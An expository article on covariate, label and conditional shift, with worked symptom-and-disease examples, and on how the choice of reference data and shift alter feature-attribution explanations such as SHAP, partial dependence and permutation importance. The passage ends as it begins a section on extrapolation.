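# Covariate shift, label shift and conditional shift: when a model's explanations can be trusted

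## What are covariate shift, label shift and conditional shift?

A supervised machine-learning model learns from examples that each pair a set of input features, X, with an outcome, Y. In a medical data set, X might be a patient's symptoms and test results, and Y might be whether the patient had a certain disease. Training fits a function that predicts Y from X. The usual reasons for trusting its predictions depend on the assumption that new cases come from the same probability distribution as the training examples, but new cases often come from a different one. For example, a hospital may adopt a model that another hospital built on its own patients, or a bank may keep using a credit model after a recession has begun. The training data come from the source distribution, and the cases on which people use the model come from the target distribution. Any difference between the two distributions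 is called distribution shift, or dataset shift.

Most research on shift is about accuracy, but shift also affects explanations. An explanation may be a ranking of the features that contributed most to a prediction, a simple model that imitates a complicated one, or advice to a rejected applicant on what to change. Each is computed from data, and the people who present an explanation seldom say which data. An explanation that was right on the source distribution can therefore be wrong on the target, and what goes wrong depends on which part of the distribution has changed. Covariate shift changes the mix of inputs, label shift changes how common each outcome is, and conditional shift changes the link between inputs and outcomes.

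### The joint distribution and its two factorizations

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of features and outcome. Probability theory offers two ways to split it into factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

P(X,Y) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

On the first line, P(X) is how common each input is, and P(Y|X) is how likely each outcome is once the input is known. A classifier that outputs probabilities estimates P(Y|X). On the second line, P(Y) is how common each outcome is (its base rate, or in medicine its prevalence), and P(X|Y) is how common each input is among cases with a given outcome. Both lines hold for any joint distribution, whatever process produced the data.

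Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any inequality between the joint distributions at training and at use. When the joint distribution changes, at least one factor on each line must change with it. The three shifts differ in which factor stays put. With S for source and T for target:

- Covariate shift: P_S(X) ≠ P_T(X), while P_S(Y|X) = P_T(Y|X).
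- Label shift: P_S(Y) ≠ P_T(Y), while P_S(X|Y) = P_T(X|Y).
- Conditional shift: P_S(Y|X) ≠ P_T(Y|X), in a way that a change in P(Y) alone does not account for. In its pure form P_S(X) = P_T(X).

The third definition needs its qualifying clause because label shift moves P(Y|X) too, as the arithmetic below makes plain.

All three comparisons assume that the source and target overlap. If a hospital trains a model on adults and then uses it on children, the source has no P(Y|X) for children to compare with the target's. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) states formally that when target inputs fall outside the source's support (roughly, the region where the source has nonzero probability), a change in P(Y|X) is ill-defined and impossible to estimate rigorously. Calling such a case covariate shift therefore means assuming, with no way to check,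 that the P(Y|X) learned from adults also holds for children.

### A symptom and a disease

A small example makes the definitions concrete. Let X be a single symptom, present (1) or absent (0), and Y a disease, present or absent. In the source population 10% of people have the disease, 80% of those who have it show the symptom, and so do 20% of those who do not:

P(Y=1) = 0.10, P(X=1|Y=1) = 0.8, P(X=1|Y=0) = 0.2

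Out of 1,000 people, 80 have both the disease and the symptom, 20 have the disease without the symptom, 180 have the symptom without the disease, and 720 have neither. So 260 people have the symptom, and P(X=1) = 0.26. Of these, 80 have the disease, so P(Y=1|X=1) = 80/260 = 0.308. Of the 740 people without the symptom, 20 have the disease, so P(Y=1|X=0) = 20/740 = 0.027.

Now let the population change, each time starting from the source.

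For covariate shift, suppose a walk-in clinic attracts people because they have the symptom, so that 38% of its patients have it. People with the symptom are equally likely to come whether or not they have the disease, so P(Y|X) does not change. The share of patients with the disease rises only to 0.38 × 0.308 + 0.62 × 0.027 = 0.134.

For label shift, suppose an epidemic triples the prevalence to 30%, while the disease still produces the symptom in 80% of cases. The symptom's frequency becomes 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.38, the same as at the walk-in clinic. But a patient with the symptom now has the disease with probability 0.24/0.38 = 0.632, about double the old value.

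For conditional shift, suppose doctors adopt stricter diagnostic criteria. People show the symptom as often as before, but only 10% of people with the symptom now count as having the disease. The rate among people without the symptom stays at 2.7%. Prevalence falls to 0.26 × 0.10 + 0.74 × 0.027 = 0.046.

| Quantity | Source | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
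| P(X=1) | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| P(Y=1) | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.30 | 0.046 |
| P(Y=1∣X=1) | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.632 | 0.10 |
| P(Y=1∣X=0) | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.097 | 0.027 |
| P(X=1∣Y=1) | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.80 | 0.565 |
| P(X=1∣Y=0) | 0.20 | 0.304 | 0.20 | 0.245 |

In the first row, two of the columns show 0.38, so someone who counts symptoms in the new population but has no diagnoses cannot tell whether prevalence is 0.134 or 0.30. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out that covariate and label shift are not symmetric for the practitioner, who can usually observe the target's inputs (here, symptoms) but not its outcomes (diagnoses). *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) adds that estimates made under the two assumptions tend to differ noticeably, as 0.134 and 0.30 do here. Telling the shifts apart takes further evidence, and there is a separate literature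 on how to do it.

### Why covariate shift and label shift normally exclude each other

In the covariate-shift column P(Y|X) is constant, and both entries for P(X|Y) have moved: people with the disease now show the symptom 87.5% of the time, because the clinic selected for it. In the label-shift column the reverse has happened. This is no accident of the numbers chosen. Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, reads:

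P(Y=1|x) / P(Y=0|x) = P(x|Y=1) / P(x|Y=0) × P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)

Under label shift, the first ratio on the right stays the same and the second changes. In the example, the prior odds rise from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of about 3.86, so the odds of disease rise by this factor for every patient, with or without the symptom. For patients with the symptom, the odds rise from 4/9 to 12/7, which raises the probability of disease from 0.308 to 0.632. P(Y|X) therefore changes unless that probability is already 0 or 1.

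That happens when the odds are zero or infinite, meaning that the input fully determines the outcome. Suppose every ill person had the symptom and no healthy person did. An epidemic would then raise P(X=1) and P(Y=1) together while P(Y=1|X=1) stayed at 1, so the change would be both covariate shift and label shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes this deterministic label as a degenerate case in which both assumptions can hold. Clear photographs of cats and dogs come close to this case, but most medical and social data do not. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the label as random given the input to allow for hidden confounders and label noise, both of which it calls common in practice.

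Exclusive though they are as pure cases, the two can still mix. *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) models the target as a reweighted sample of the source, with one weight that depends on the covariates and another that depends on the outcome:

P_T(x,y) ∝ w_X(x) w_Y(y) P_S(x,y)

The result is covariate shift if w_Y is constant and label shift if w_X is constant. In the walk-in clinic example, people with the symptom have a weight of 0.38/0.26, or 1.46, and everybody else has a weight of 0.84. In the epidemic example, the ill have a weight of 3 and the healthy 0.78. A clinic that over-recruited both people with the symptom and people with the disease would need both weights, and then both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) would change.

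The stricter diagnostic criteria do not fit this formula. We can check this with the odds ratio, which is the odds of disease with the symptom divided by the odds without it. The ratio is 16 in the source. Weights that depend only on x or only on y cancel out of it, so it is still 16 after the covariate shift and after the label shift. Under the stricter criteria, in the last column of the table, it drops to 4 because the symptom has become weaker evidence of the disease.

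### Contexts

A population is rarely all of one kind. Patients come from several hospitals, in several seasons, and laboratories test them on different machines. People send a language model many types of prompt. Writing c for the context, meaning the circumstances in which inputs and outcomes arise, the joint distribution is a weighted average:

P(X,Y) = Σ_c P(c) P(X,Y|c)

Here P(c) is the mix of contexts and P(X,Y|c) is the distribution of X and Y within each context. A shift can come from a change in either. Often only the mix changes, and the kind of shift then depends on what the contexts have in common. If P(Y|X,c) is the same in every context, a new mix can change P(X) but not P(Y|X), which is covariate shift. If the contexts share P(X|Y,c) instead, the result is label shift. The epidemic is an example of label shift. If prevalence is 10% in ordinary weeks and 50% in epidemic weeks,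 and the disease produces the symptom equally often in both, a year split evenly between them has the 30% prevalence shown in the table.

When the link between X and Y differs across contexts, a change in the mix of contexts can produce a conditional shift even if nothing changes within any of them. For example, one hospital might follow the source column of the table and a second, with the stricter criteria, the last column, with the symptom equally common in both. If a model is trained at the first hospital and then used on equal numbers of patients from each, P(Y=1|X=1) falls from 0.308 to about 0.204, halfway between the first hospital's value and the second's 0.10. If the records don't show which hospital a patient came from, the shift looks like a change in the disease.

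Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish the types of shift from their causes. They name two common causes, a biased way of collecting the training sample and an environment that changes over time or from place to place. The same cause can produce any of the three types. Kellis, in *Dataset Shift*, a lecture on machine learning for healthcare, gives the example of American hospitals moving from one version of the international disease codes (ICD-9) to the next (ICD-10), where a single old code can correspond to two new ones. The features that describe the patients change even though the patients are the same people.

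### Causal and anticausal prediction

The definitions so far don't involve causes, and any joint distribution of X and Y can be factored as either P(X)P(Y|X) or P(Y)P(X|Y). But the causal direction between X and Y is often the best available guide to which of these four factors will stay constant in a population not yet observed.

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, start from a cause C and an effect E. They call P(E|C) the mechanism that turns cause into effect, and assume that it is independent of P(C). This means that the mechanism contains no information about how common the causes are, and that a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Their example is gene splicing. The basic splicing machinery may be stable across species even though genomes differ, so a model of the machinery has some chance of working for another species.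 The opposite factorization, into P(E) and P(C|E), isn't modular in this way, because both terms depend on the mechanism and on the distribution of causes. A change in either the mechanism or that distribution therefore usually changes both terms.

Which shift to expect depends on whether the model predicts an effect or a cause. In causal prediction, the features are causes and the outcome is their effect. P(Y|X) is then the mechanism, and a change in the inputs gives no reason to expect it to change, which is why one might assume covariate shift. In anticausal prediction, the features are effects and the model predicts their cause. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. The mechanism is now P(X|Y). If people start writing more 7s, P(X|Y) should stay the same while P(Y|X) changes, which is label shift.

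Kellis uses predicting future health from current health as an example of covariate shift, and diagnostic testing while disease prevalence changes as an example of label shift. The symptom-and-disease example is also a case of label shift.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients had the disease. The following January, it flags 5% of patients. Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) has not changed, so we could take the 5% more or less at face value. Under label shift, the classifier is still using an outdated base rate and will underestimate pneumonia whenever the image is unclear, so the true prevalence is probably above 5%. Lipton, Wang and Smola prefer the label shift interpretation because pneumonia causes the X-ray findings.

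Schölkopf and colleagues state several limits of the argument from causes. They treat a single cause and a single effect, with no unobserved common cause, and they present the independence of mechanism and input as a plausible assumption about nature, not a theorem. A fitted model may also need adjustment even when P(Y|X) is unchanged. With finite data, training favours simple functions that fit well where the source had many examples, and the target's examples may lie elsewhere. In medicine, Kellis says, people commonly assume that the distribution of future health given current health will stay the same, but it usually doesn't, and new treatments alone are enough to change it.

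We also can't infer from causal direction how the data were selected. The walk-in clinic is an anticausal problem because disease causes the symptoms, but it still produces a covariate shift because patients select themselves only by their symptoms. A researcher who recruits fixed numbers of ill and healthy people imposes a label shift, regardless of the causal direction.

Many real data sets contain both causes and effects of the outcome Y. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) analyses a setting with causal features X_C, effect features X_E and a domain D, such as a hospital, that influences only the causal features. The joint distribution within a domain is the product of P(X_C|D), P(Y|X_C) and P(X_E|Y). Only the first factor varies between domains. The other two, which describe how the causes produce the outcome and how the outcome produces its effects, are the same in every domain.

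Given all the features, Y does not depend on the domain, so covariate shift holds. If the causal features are left out, the same change of population becomes label shift. Adding age to the running example shows this. Suppose 42% of older people and 2% of younger people have the disease, and the symptom depends only on the disease. If 20% of the source population is older, prevalence is 10%, as before. If 70% of the target population is older, prevalence is 30%. For a model that takes age and symptom as inputs, this is covariate shift, because an older patient with the symptom has the disease with probability 0.743 in both populations. For a model that takes only the symptom, it is the label shift shown in the table, where the probability of disease given the symptom rises from 0.308 to 0.632 but the model still predicts 0.308. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) examines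 whether covariate shift still holds in general when some covariates are removed; in this example it does not. The kind of shift therefore depends on which features X contains.

### The names and their history

These ideas are older than their current names. Lipton and colleagues trace them to econometrics in the 1970s, when James Heckman studied biased sample selection and Charles Manski and Steven Lerman studied samples drawn according to the outcome, a close analogue of label shift. The term "covariate shift" came into use around 2000. "Dataset shift" comes from the book *Dataset shift in machine learning* (2009), edited by Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, whose first chapter is Amos Storkey's "When Training and Test Sets Are Different". Storkey used a causal model to define both covariate shift and prior probability shift, the older name for label shift. Schölkopf and colleagues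 credit him with describing the two basic cases of their scheme before they did.

When Moreno-Torres and colleagues reviewed the field three years later, they found inconsistent terminology. Researchers used at least six names for dataset shift in general. Some definitions of covariate shift held P(Y|X) constant, several did not mention it, and one, in a paper co-written by a member of the review team, required it to change. Another paper gave two definitions that were not equivalent. Label shift also has synonyms, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) lists target shift and global drift among them.

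The review's remedy was to include causal direction in the definitions. Under its definitions, covariate shift can occur only where X causes Y, and prior probability shift only where Y causes X. Concept shift means a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) constant where X causes Y, and a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) constant where Y causes X. The name of a shift then depends on a causal judgement that the data may not support. Two of the three shifts in the table would also lose their names. The walk-in clinic would not count as covariate shift, because the disease causes the symptom. The stricter criteria alter P(Y) as well as P(X|Y), so they would not count as concept shift and would fall into a residual category that the review described as rare and, at the time, impossible to solve.

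"Conditional shift" is the easiest of the terms to misread, because it can refer to a change in either P(X|Y) or P(Y|X). *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), by Zhang and colleagues, uses it for a change in P(X|Y), within certain constraints, while P(Y) stays fixed. If both change, the paper calls it generalized target shift. Elsewhere, a change in P(Y|X) is called conditional shift, concept shift or concept drift. From here on, conditional shift means a change in P(Y|X) that a change in P(Y) alone does not account for. The case in Zhang and colleagues' paper, where P(X|Y) changes and P(Y) does not, is called class-conditional shift.

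Even carefully chosen names don't always prevent mistakes. The textbook chapter that defines covariate shift by a constant P(Y|X) describes a start-up that developed a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company used university students as healthy controls. The chapter calls the result extreme covariate shift. But in the training data, blood with signs of age came almost entirely from patients, while in the clinic much of it would come from healthy men. P(Y|X) was therefore different, so this was not covariate shift by the chapter's own definition. Kellis's lecture makes a similar mistake. It defines label shift by a constant P(X|Y) but later gives as an example a change in the meaning of "diabetes", which would normally change the characteristics of people with the diagnosis.

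The same trouble arises with rotated digits. Engineers often test an image classifier by distorting the pictures in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. *Dataset Shifts*, a blog post by mmahsereci, explains that volunteers received printed forms with the digits they were to write, so the labels came before the images. Distorting the images changes P(X|Y) but not P(Y). This is concept shift for Moreno-Torres and colleagues and conditional shift in the 2013 sense, but mmahsereci complains that in everyday usage nearly any change in the inputs is called covariate shift. "P(X|Y) changed and P(Y) did not" is longer than any of these names but unambiguous. It also makes it easier to notice that we haven't said whether P(Y|X) changed. If the training set contained no rotated digits, we can't answer that from the source distribution.

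## What does an explanation claim, and about which data?

The definitions of shift concern data, so to work out how a shift affects an explanation, we also need to know what the explanation is about. This varies even among people who use the same software. A bank's auditor wants to know how one scoring model treats applicants, while a biologist who fits a model to patients' gene activity wants to learn about the disease and would accept another model that predicts as well.

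### The model, the learner and the world

Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a paper on a software package that measures how important features are, distinguish three targets for such an analysis:

- One fitted model. The analyst takes a fixed model f and measures how it uses the features.
- The learning procedure. The same algorithm produces a somewhat different model from each new training sample, so the analyst refits it many times and measures how much models of this kind rely on each feature.
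- The real relation between inputs and outcomes. Under squared error the best possible prediction is f₀(x) = E[Y|X=x], the average outcome among cases with input x. Nobody has f₀ outside simulations, so analysts approximate it with the strongest model they can build.

When Y is 0 or 1, f₀(x) is P(Y=1|X=x). The third target therefore changes whenever P(Y|X) does, under label shift as well as conditional shift, while an already fitted model stays the same.

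In the symptom-and-disease example, suppose a hospital trains a model on 100 people, 26 of whom have the symptom. The real probability of illness given the symptom is 0.308, so we would expect 8 of the 26 to be ill, but in this sample 10 are. The model therefore gives a patient with the symptom a probability of 10/26, or 0.385, which is the right number for an explanation of this model. Retraining on many such samples would give values scattered around 0.308 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, which is a fact about the learning procedure.

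An explanation is faithful to the model if it correctly describes what the fitted model does. It is true of the world if it correctly describes how inputs and outcomes are related in the target distribution. The hospital's explanation can be perfectly faithful and still give the wrong probability. A faithful explanation is true of the world only if the model is close to f₀ on the source and the source's P(Y|X) holds in the target. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) lists reasons a computed explanation can differ from the ground truth even within a single distribution: the learner's bias, its variance, and the random error of averaging over a finite sample. A change in P(Y|X) adds an error that more training data from the source cannot remove.

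Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give an example of each aim in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* A rejected loan applicant needs to know about the bank's particular model, while a cancer researcher wants to know which genes determine the response to a drug. To study the second case with a known answer, they took real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that keeps few features and tends to pick one or two genes from a group that rise and fall together. An explanation that is faithful to the model gives no credit to the genes the Lasso dropped, even if they are among the 40. Rankings that spread credit over correlated genes recovered more of the 40, but they also credited genes the model did not use.

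Neither aim is causal. Burk and colleagues warn that a feature can be important for prediction without affecting the outcome. The symptom helps predict the disease, but relieving the symptom would not cure the disease.

### Where the data enter each method

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that explain single predictions, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. Many methods assume a reference distribution D, which is the data against which an explanation compares a prediction or from which it draws replacement values. In the formulas below, f is the model, x is the case to explain, X_j is feature j and X_−j is all the other features.

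Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who join a team one at a time. Here the players are features and the payoff is the prediction. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the features in the set S keep their values from x and the others take values from a random member R of the reference data:

v(S) = E_{R∼D}[ f(x_S, R_−S) ]

The Shapley value of feature i is the change in v when we reveal feature i, averaged over all orders in which we could reveal the d features:

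φ_i = Σ_{S without i} |S|! (d−|S|−1)! / d! × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The Shapley values add up to f(x) − E_D[f(R)], the difference between this prediction and the average prediction over the distribution D. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) treats the calculation as a function of the case, the model and the distribution. Some versions of SHAP, a common family of methods for estimating these values, make the replacement values depend on the features already revealed.

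We can do the symptom model by hand, with f(1) = 0.308, f(0) = 0.027 and the source population as D. There is one feature, so there is one order. Before we reveal the symptom, the average prediction is

v(∅) = E[f(X)] = 0.26 × 0.308 + 0.74 × 0.027 = 0.100

and afterwards, for a patient who has it, the prediction is 0.308. The Shapley value is therefore

φ = f(1) − E[f(X)] = 0.308 − 0.100 = 0.208

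For a patient without the symptom, the result is 0.027 − 0.100 = −0.073. If p is the share of the reference group with the symptom, the result for a patient with the symptom can be written as (1 − p) × [f(1) − f(0)] = 0.74 × 0.281. The difference in brackets comes from the model, and the factor 1 − p comes from the data.

With two features, the order in which we reveal them starts to matter. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) use a toy hiring model for a moving company that outputs 1 for men who are good lifters and 0 for everyone else. In the reference group of imaginary applicants, 90% are men and 50% are good lifters, all of them men, so the average prediction is 0.5. If we reveal the sex of a man who lifts well first, the average stays at 0.5, because half of the reference group can lift, and revealing his lifting then adds 0.5. If we reveal his lifting first, the average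 rises by 0.4 to 0.9, and his sex adds the last 0.1. Averaged over the two orders, sex gets (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.05 and lifting gets (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45.

If D instead contains all four combinations of sex and lifting equally often, the average prediction is 0.25. The first feature we reveal adds 0.25 and the second adds 0.5, so each feature gets the average of the two, 0.375. The model has not changed, and it treats the two features alike. Sex received only 0.05 before because women were rare among the applicants, and anyone using that figure to check the model for discrimination could easily be misled.

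*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) includes a reference distribution in its definitions. A set of features is ε-sufficient if, when those features keep their values and the rest vary according to that distribution, the average prediction stays within ε of the original. For our applicant, keeping good lifting fixed gives an average prediction of 0.9 over the company's applicants and 0.5 over the even mix, so good lifting is 0.1-sufficient with respect to the company's applicants but not the even mix.

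Partial dependence describes the model as a whole. The analyst sets feature j to a value z for everybody in the data, averages the predictions, and repeats this for each z:

PD_j(z) = E_{X_−j∼D}[ f(z, X_−j) ]

For good lifting in the hiring model this is 0.9, and it would be 0.5 if half the applicants were women. If the model adds a function of feature j to a function of the other features, changing D only moves the curve up or down. If feature j interacts with the others, changing D can also change the curve's shape.

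Accumulated local effects replace the average over everybody with an average over the cases that actually have a value near v. For each v the method takes the slope of the prediction in feature j, averages it over those cases, and adds up the averages from a starting point z₀ to z, where c is a constant that fixes the curve's height:

ALE_j(z) = ∫_{z₀}^{z} E_D[ ∂f/∂x_j (v, X_−j) | X_j = v ] dv + c

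Permutation importance goes back to Leo Breiman's work of 2001, as *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) recounts. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, which breaks its link with everything else, and measures how much the error of the fixed model grows. With L for the loss and X̃_j for the shuffled feature:

PFI_j = E[ L(Y, f(X̃_j, X_−j)) ] − E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

Both averages need outcomes as well as inputs. In the symptom example, shuffling raises the average squared error from 0.075 to 0.105, an importance of 0.030. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) uses the ratio of the two errors, here about 1.4, and calls it "model reliance". If the hospital instead retrained the model without the symptom, the new model would predict 0.10 for everyone and have an error of 0.090, an increase of only 0.015. Shuffling raises the error more because the old model still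 bases its predictions on the symptom, even though the shuffled values carry no information about the outcome.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a surrogate model g, usually linear, to the predictions of f at random points z around the case. Q_x is the recipe for drawing the points, and π_x gives nearby points more weight:

g = argmin_g E_{z∼Q_x}[ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z))² ]

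*Do Not Explain Without Context* (Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues, 2021) classes LIME as only indirectly dependent on the data distribution, because the recipe for generating its samples need not follow P(X). In practice, LIME software for tabular data often takes the spread of each feature from the training set. The paper puts gradient-based explanations in the same class. A gradient is the slope ∂f/∂x_j at x, so computing it requires no other case. Integrated Gradients, a refinement, adds up slopes along a path from a reference input to x, so it does compare x with another input.

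A counterfactual explanation is the nearest input x′ that would obtain a different decision, for example a score of at least t:

x′ = argmin_{x′} dist(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ t

The explanation depends on the data if the analyst scales each feature by its typical spread when measuring distance, or rules out inputs that hardly ever occur.

| Method | Depends directly on P(X) | Also uses Y | Where the data enter |
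|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Yes | No | Replacement values and the average prediction |
| Partial dependence | Yes | No | Average over the other features |
| Accumulated local effects | Yes | No | Average over cases near each value |
| Permutation importance | Yes | Yes | Both error averages |
| LIME | No | No | Possibly the spread of the random points |
| Gradients | No | No | Nowhere, once the model is fixed |
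| Counterfactual explanations | No | No | Possibly the distance measure, or limits on x′ |

All seven methods depend on the source distribution through f, which was fitted to that distribution in training. Woźnica and colleagues also note that analysts often average LIME or gradient explanations over many cases to describe a whole model, and the average then also depends on P(X) through the choice of cases. The methods measure different things, so they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

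### One model, several sets of reference data

Woźnica and colleagues held the model fixed in three cases and changed only the data behind the explanation.

The first case uses a public credit data set and a gradient-boosting model (a sum of many small decision trees) that predicts late payment from ten variables. SHAP values were computed for one applicant, who later defaulted but whose predicted risk was close to the median, against three comparison groups. Monthly income mattered most when the applicant was compared with all applicants or with those who had paid. In the comparison with defaulters, income ranked below the number of payments more than 90 days late and the share of available credit in use. The share of credit in use lowered the prediction in the comparison with defaulters but raised it in the other two.

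Merrick and Taly proved that a Shapley value against a group is the average of the Shapley values against each of its members, which accounts for this pattern. In the symptom example, the value of 0.208 is the weighted average of 0.225 against the 90% of people without the disease and 0.056 against the 10% with it. Defaulters are rare in the credit data (6.7% of cases in a version that another team used), so the comparison with everyone is almost entirely a comparison with payers.

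The same reversal occurs in a model simple enough to check by hand. Woźnica and colleagues score customers by 5/3 × wages + 2/3 × savings. For a linear model, as Chen and colleagues show, the Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the reference mean:

φ_i = β_i (x_i − μ_i)

Payers average 75 in wages and 60 in savings, defaulters average 25 and 40, and the customer has 40 and 35. (The paper prints the two variables in the opposite order, but only putting wages first reproduces the signs it reports.) With payers as the reference data, wages contribute 5/3 × (40 − 75) = −58 and savings −17. If 80% of the reference data are defaulters, average wages are 35, so the customer's wages contribute +8 and savings −6. The contribution of wages turns positive once defaulters make up more than 70% of the reference data, even though the customer, the formula and the score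 stay the same.

In the second case, the model predicts a footballer's market value from his ratings in a video game. One prediction is for the goalkeeper Yuriy Lodygin, whose rating for goalkeeping reflexes is 82. When he is compared with all players, this rating raises his predicted value more than any other, because outfield players have very low ratings for reflexes. When he is compared with other goalkeepers, it still raises his predicted value, but by less. When he is compared with the most valuable goalkeepers, whose ratings are higher than 82, it lowers his predicted value. The first comparison explains what sets him apart from footballers in general, while the third is the one he needs if he wants to know what to work on.

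The heart-disease case is different because the reference data look almost the same. Woźnica and colleagues trained a support vector classifier, a standard type of nonlinear model, and then altered the data set with a technique designed to distort partial dependence curves. The distribution of each variable hardly changed, and predictions on the altered data differed from the originals by 0.07 on average. Yet the partial dependence curve for one variable, which rises or falls steadily on the original data, loses that trend on the altered data. The curve of accumulated local effects also looks quite different. If the model had no interactions, new data could only move its partial dependence curve up or down, and the trend would remain. The variable therefore affects predictions differently for different patients, which a single averaged curve does not show. Because the data were altered deliberately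 to distort the curve, the result does not show how often ordinary changes in data would do the same.

### Is this only a choice of question?

Merrick and Taly argue that nothing has gone wrong in these cases. In their view, someone who asks why an application failed has another outcome in mind, and the reference data should reflect that outcome. In their example, a loan model that accepts 15% of applications rejected a borrower with a high income. Credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income had attributions of 0.00 when the application was compared with all applications. They had attributions of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when it was compared with accepted applications, which is the comparison the borrower wants. The number of recently opened accounts ranked first in both comparisons, with an attribution of 0.11 in the second. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution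 in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also chooses its reference data deliberately, using only harmless network traffic so that each attribution contrasts a connection with normal ones.

The reply works well for the loan applicant and the goalkeeper. We can put each comparison into words, name a person who would want it, and compute every answer exactly in the linear example. The reply works less well for the heart-disease model. An auditor who asks how predictions depend on a variable among these patients would find a trend with one file and none with the other, and could not distinguish the files by summarizing the patients one variable at a time. Whoever supplied the file may therefore have chosen between the two questions for the auditor.

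Another weakness in the reply is that people often rely on a default comparison, so they get the answer to a question they didn't ask. SHAP usually compares a prediction with the average prediction, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no case with that prediction. The symptom model's average is 0.100, but every patient gets either 0.308 or 0.027. Merrick and Taly found a worse default when explaining a model of adult incomes. When they drew reference values uniformly from the whole range of each feature, as one existing method does, capital gains received an attribution of −0.79 and no other feature received more than 0.04 in size. The person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the data.

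*RelShap* (2026) argues, more mildly, that the choice of reference data has negligible impact as long as they stay aligned with the training distribution. This is right for two large random samples from one population, since both would give a p close to 0.26 in the symptom example. But *RelShap* excludes significant shifts, and the heart-disease case suggests that the alignment has to cover how variables combine as well as each variable separately. The formulas are not wrong, but an attribution is incomplete without its reference data, which a reader cannot recover from the numbers.

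### Rerunning SHAP on the same prediction

Even when the question is settled, two runs can give different answers. Exact Shapley values require every subset of features and the whole reference distribution, so most software estimates them by sampling. If we estimate the symptom example from 100 random people, the result falls between about 0.184 and 0.232 in 95% of runs, because the share of people with the symptom varies between samples. This variation is harmless with one feature, but with ten it can change which feature ranks first.

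Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often that happens. They fixed the trained model and the case, ran SHAP five times with 100 background rows (the sample that stands in for D), and compared the runs in pairs. The results below are for Kernel SHAP, a widely used estimator, and for a neural network designed for tables unless another model is named. On the Give Me Some Credit data, which Woźnica and colleagues had also used, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons. The five runs did not all put the same feature first for 67.7% of the 9,000 test cases, compared with 8.1% and 11.4% of cases on two smaller data sets, about German borrowers and diabetes respectively.

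One German borrower had a predicted probability of bad credit risk of 0.94. In one run, the top three features were credit amount, existing credits and loan duration, while in another they were savings, checking account and credit history. No feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs. This case is extreme, since the median borrower in those data had three features that reached the top three in at least four runs. The numerical changes were mostly small and barely affected a measure of overall distance between explanations. But small changes can reorder features with similar attributions, and people usually read explanations as rankings.

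Using more background data makes the top three features differ less often. On the credit data, the share of comparisons in which they differed fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600. For diabetes, it rounded to zero when all 313 training rows served as background. For the German borrowers, 9–13% of comparisons still differed in most of the neural-network setups, even with all 790 rows. On that data, the estimator also samples from the 65,536 possible subsets of 16 features, which adds randomness beyond that from the background.

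Stable results can also measure a different quantity from the one intended. Hwang and colleagues tried a common shortcut that replaces the training data with 100 cluster centres. The results varied much less from run to run, but for a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features differed from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for 100 random rows. Hwang and colleagues do not call this an error, because the cluster centres are a different reference distribution and so define a different Shapley value.

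Because of this variation, some of the difference between explanations before and after a shift would have appeared without the shift. In an experiment on census data, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reruns SHAP and LIME on unchanged inputs to obtain a noise floor. It also checks whether the prediction has changed, because an attribution that changes along with the prediction is a different finding from one that changes while the prediction stays the same.

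## What happens when an explanation method tests a model on inputs that never occur?

Many explanation methods replace some of a case's features with values from other cases and record how the prediction changes. If the features are correlated, this produces combinations absent from the data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an earlier version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, gives the example of a model that takes both sex and pregnancy as inputs. Shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

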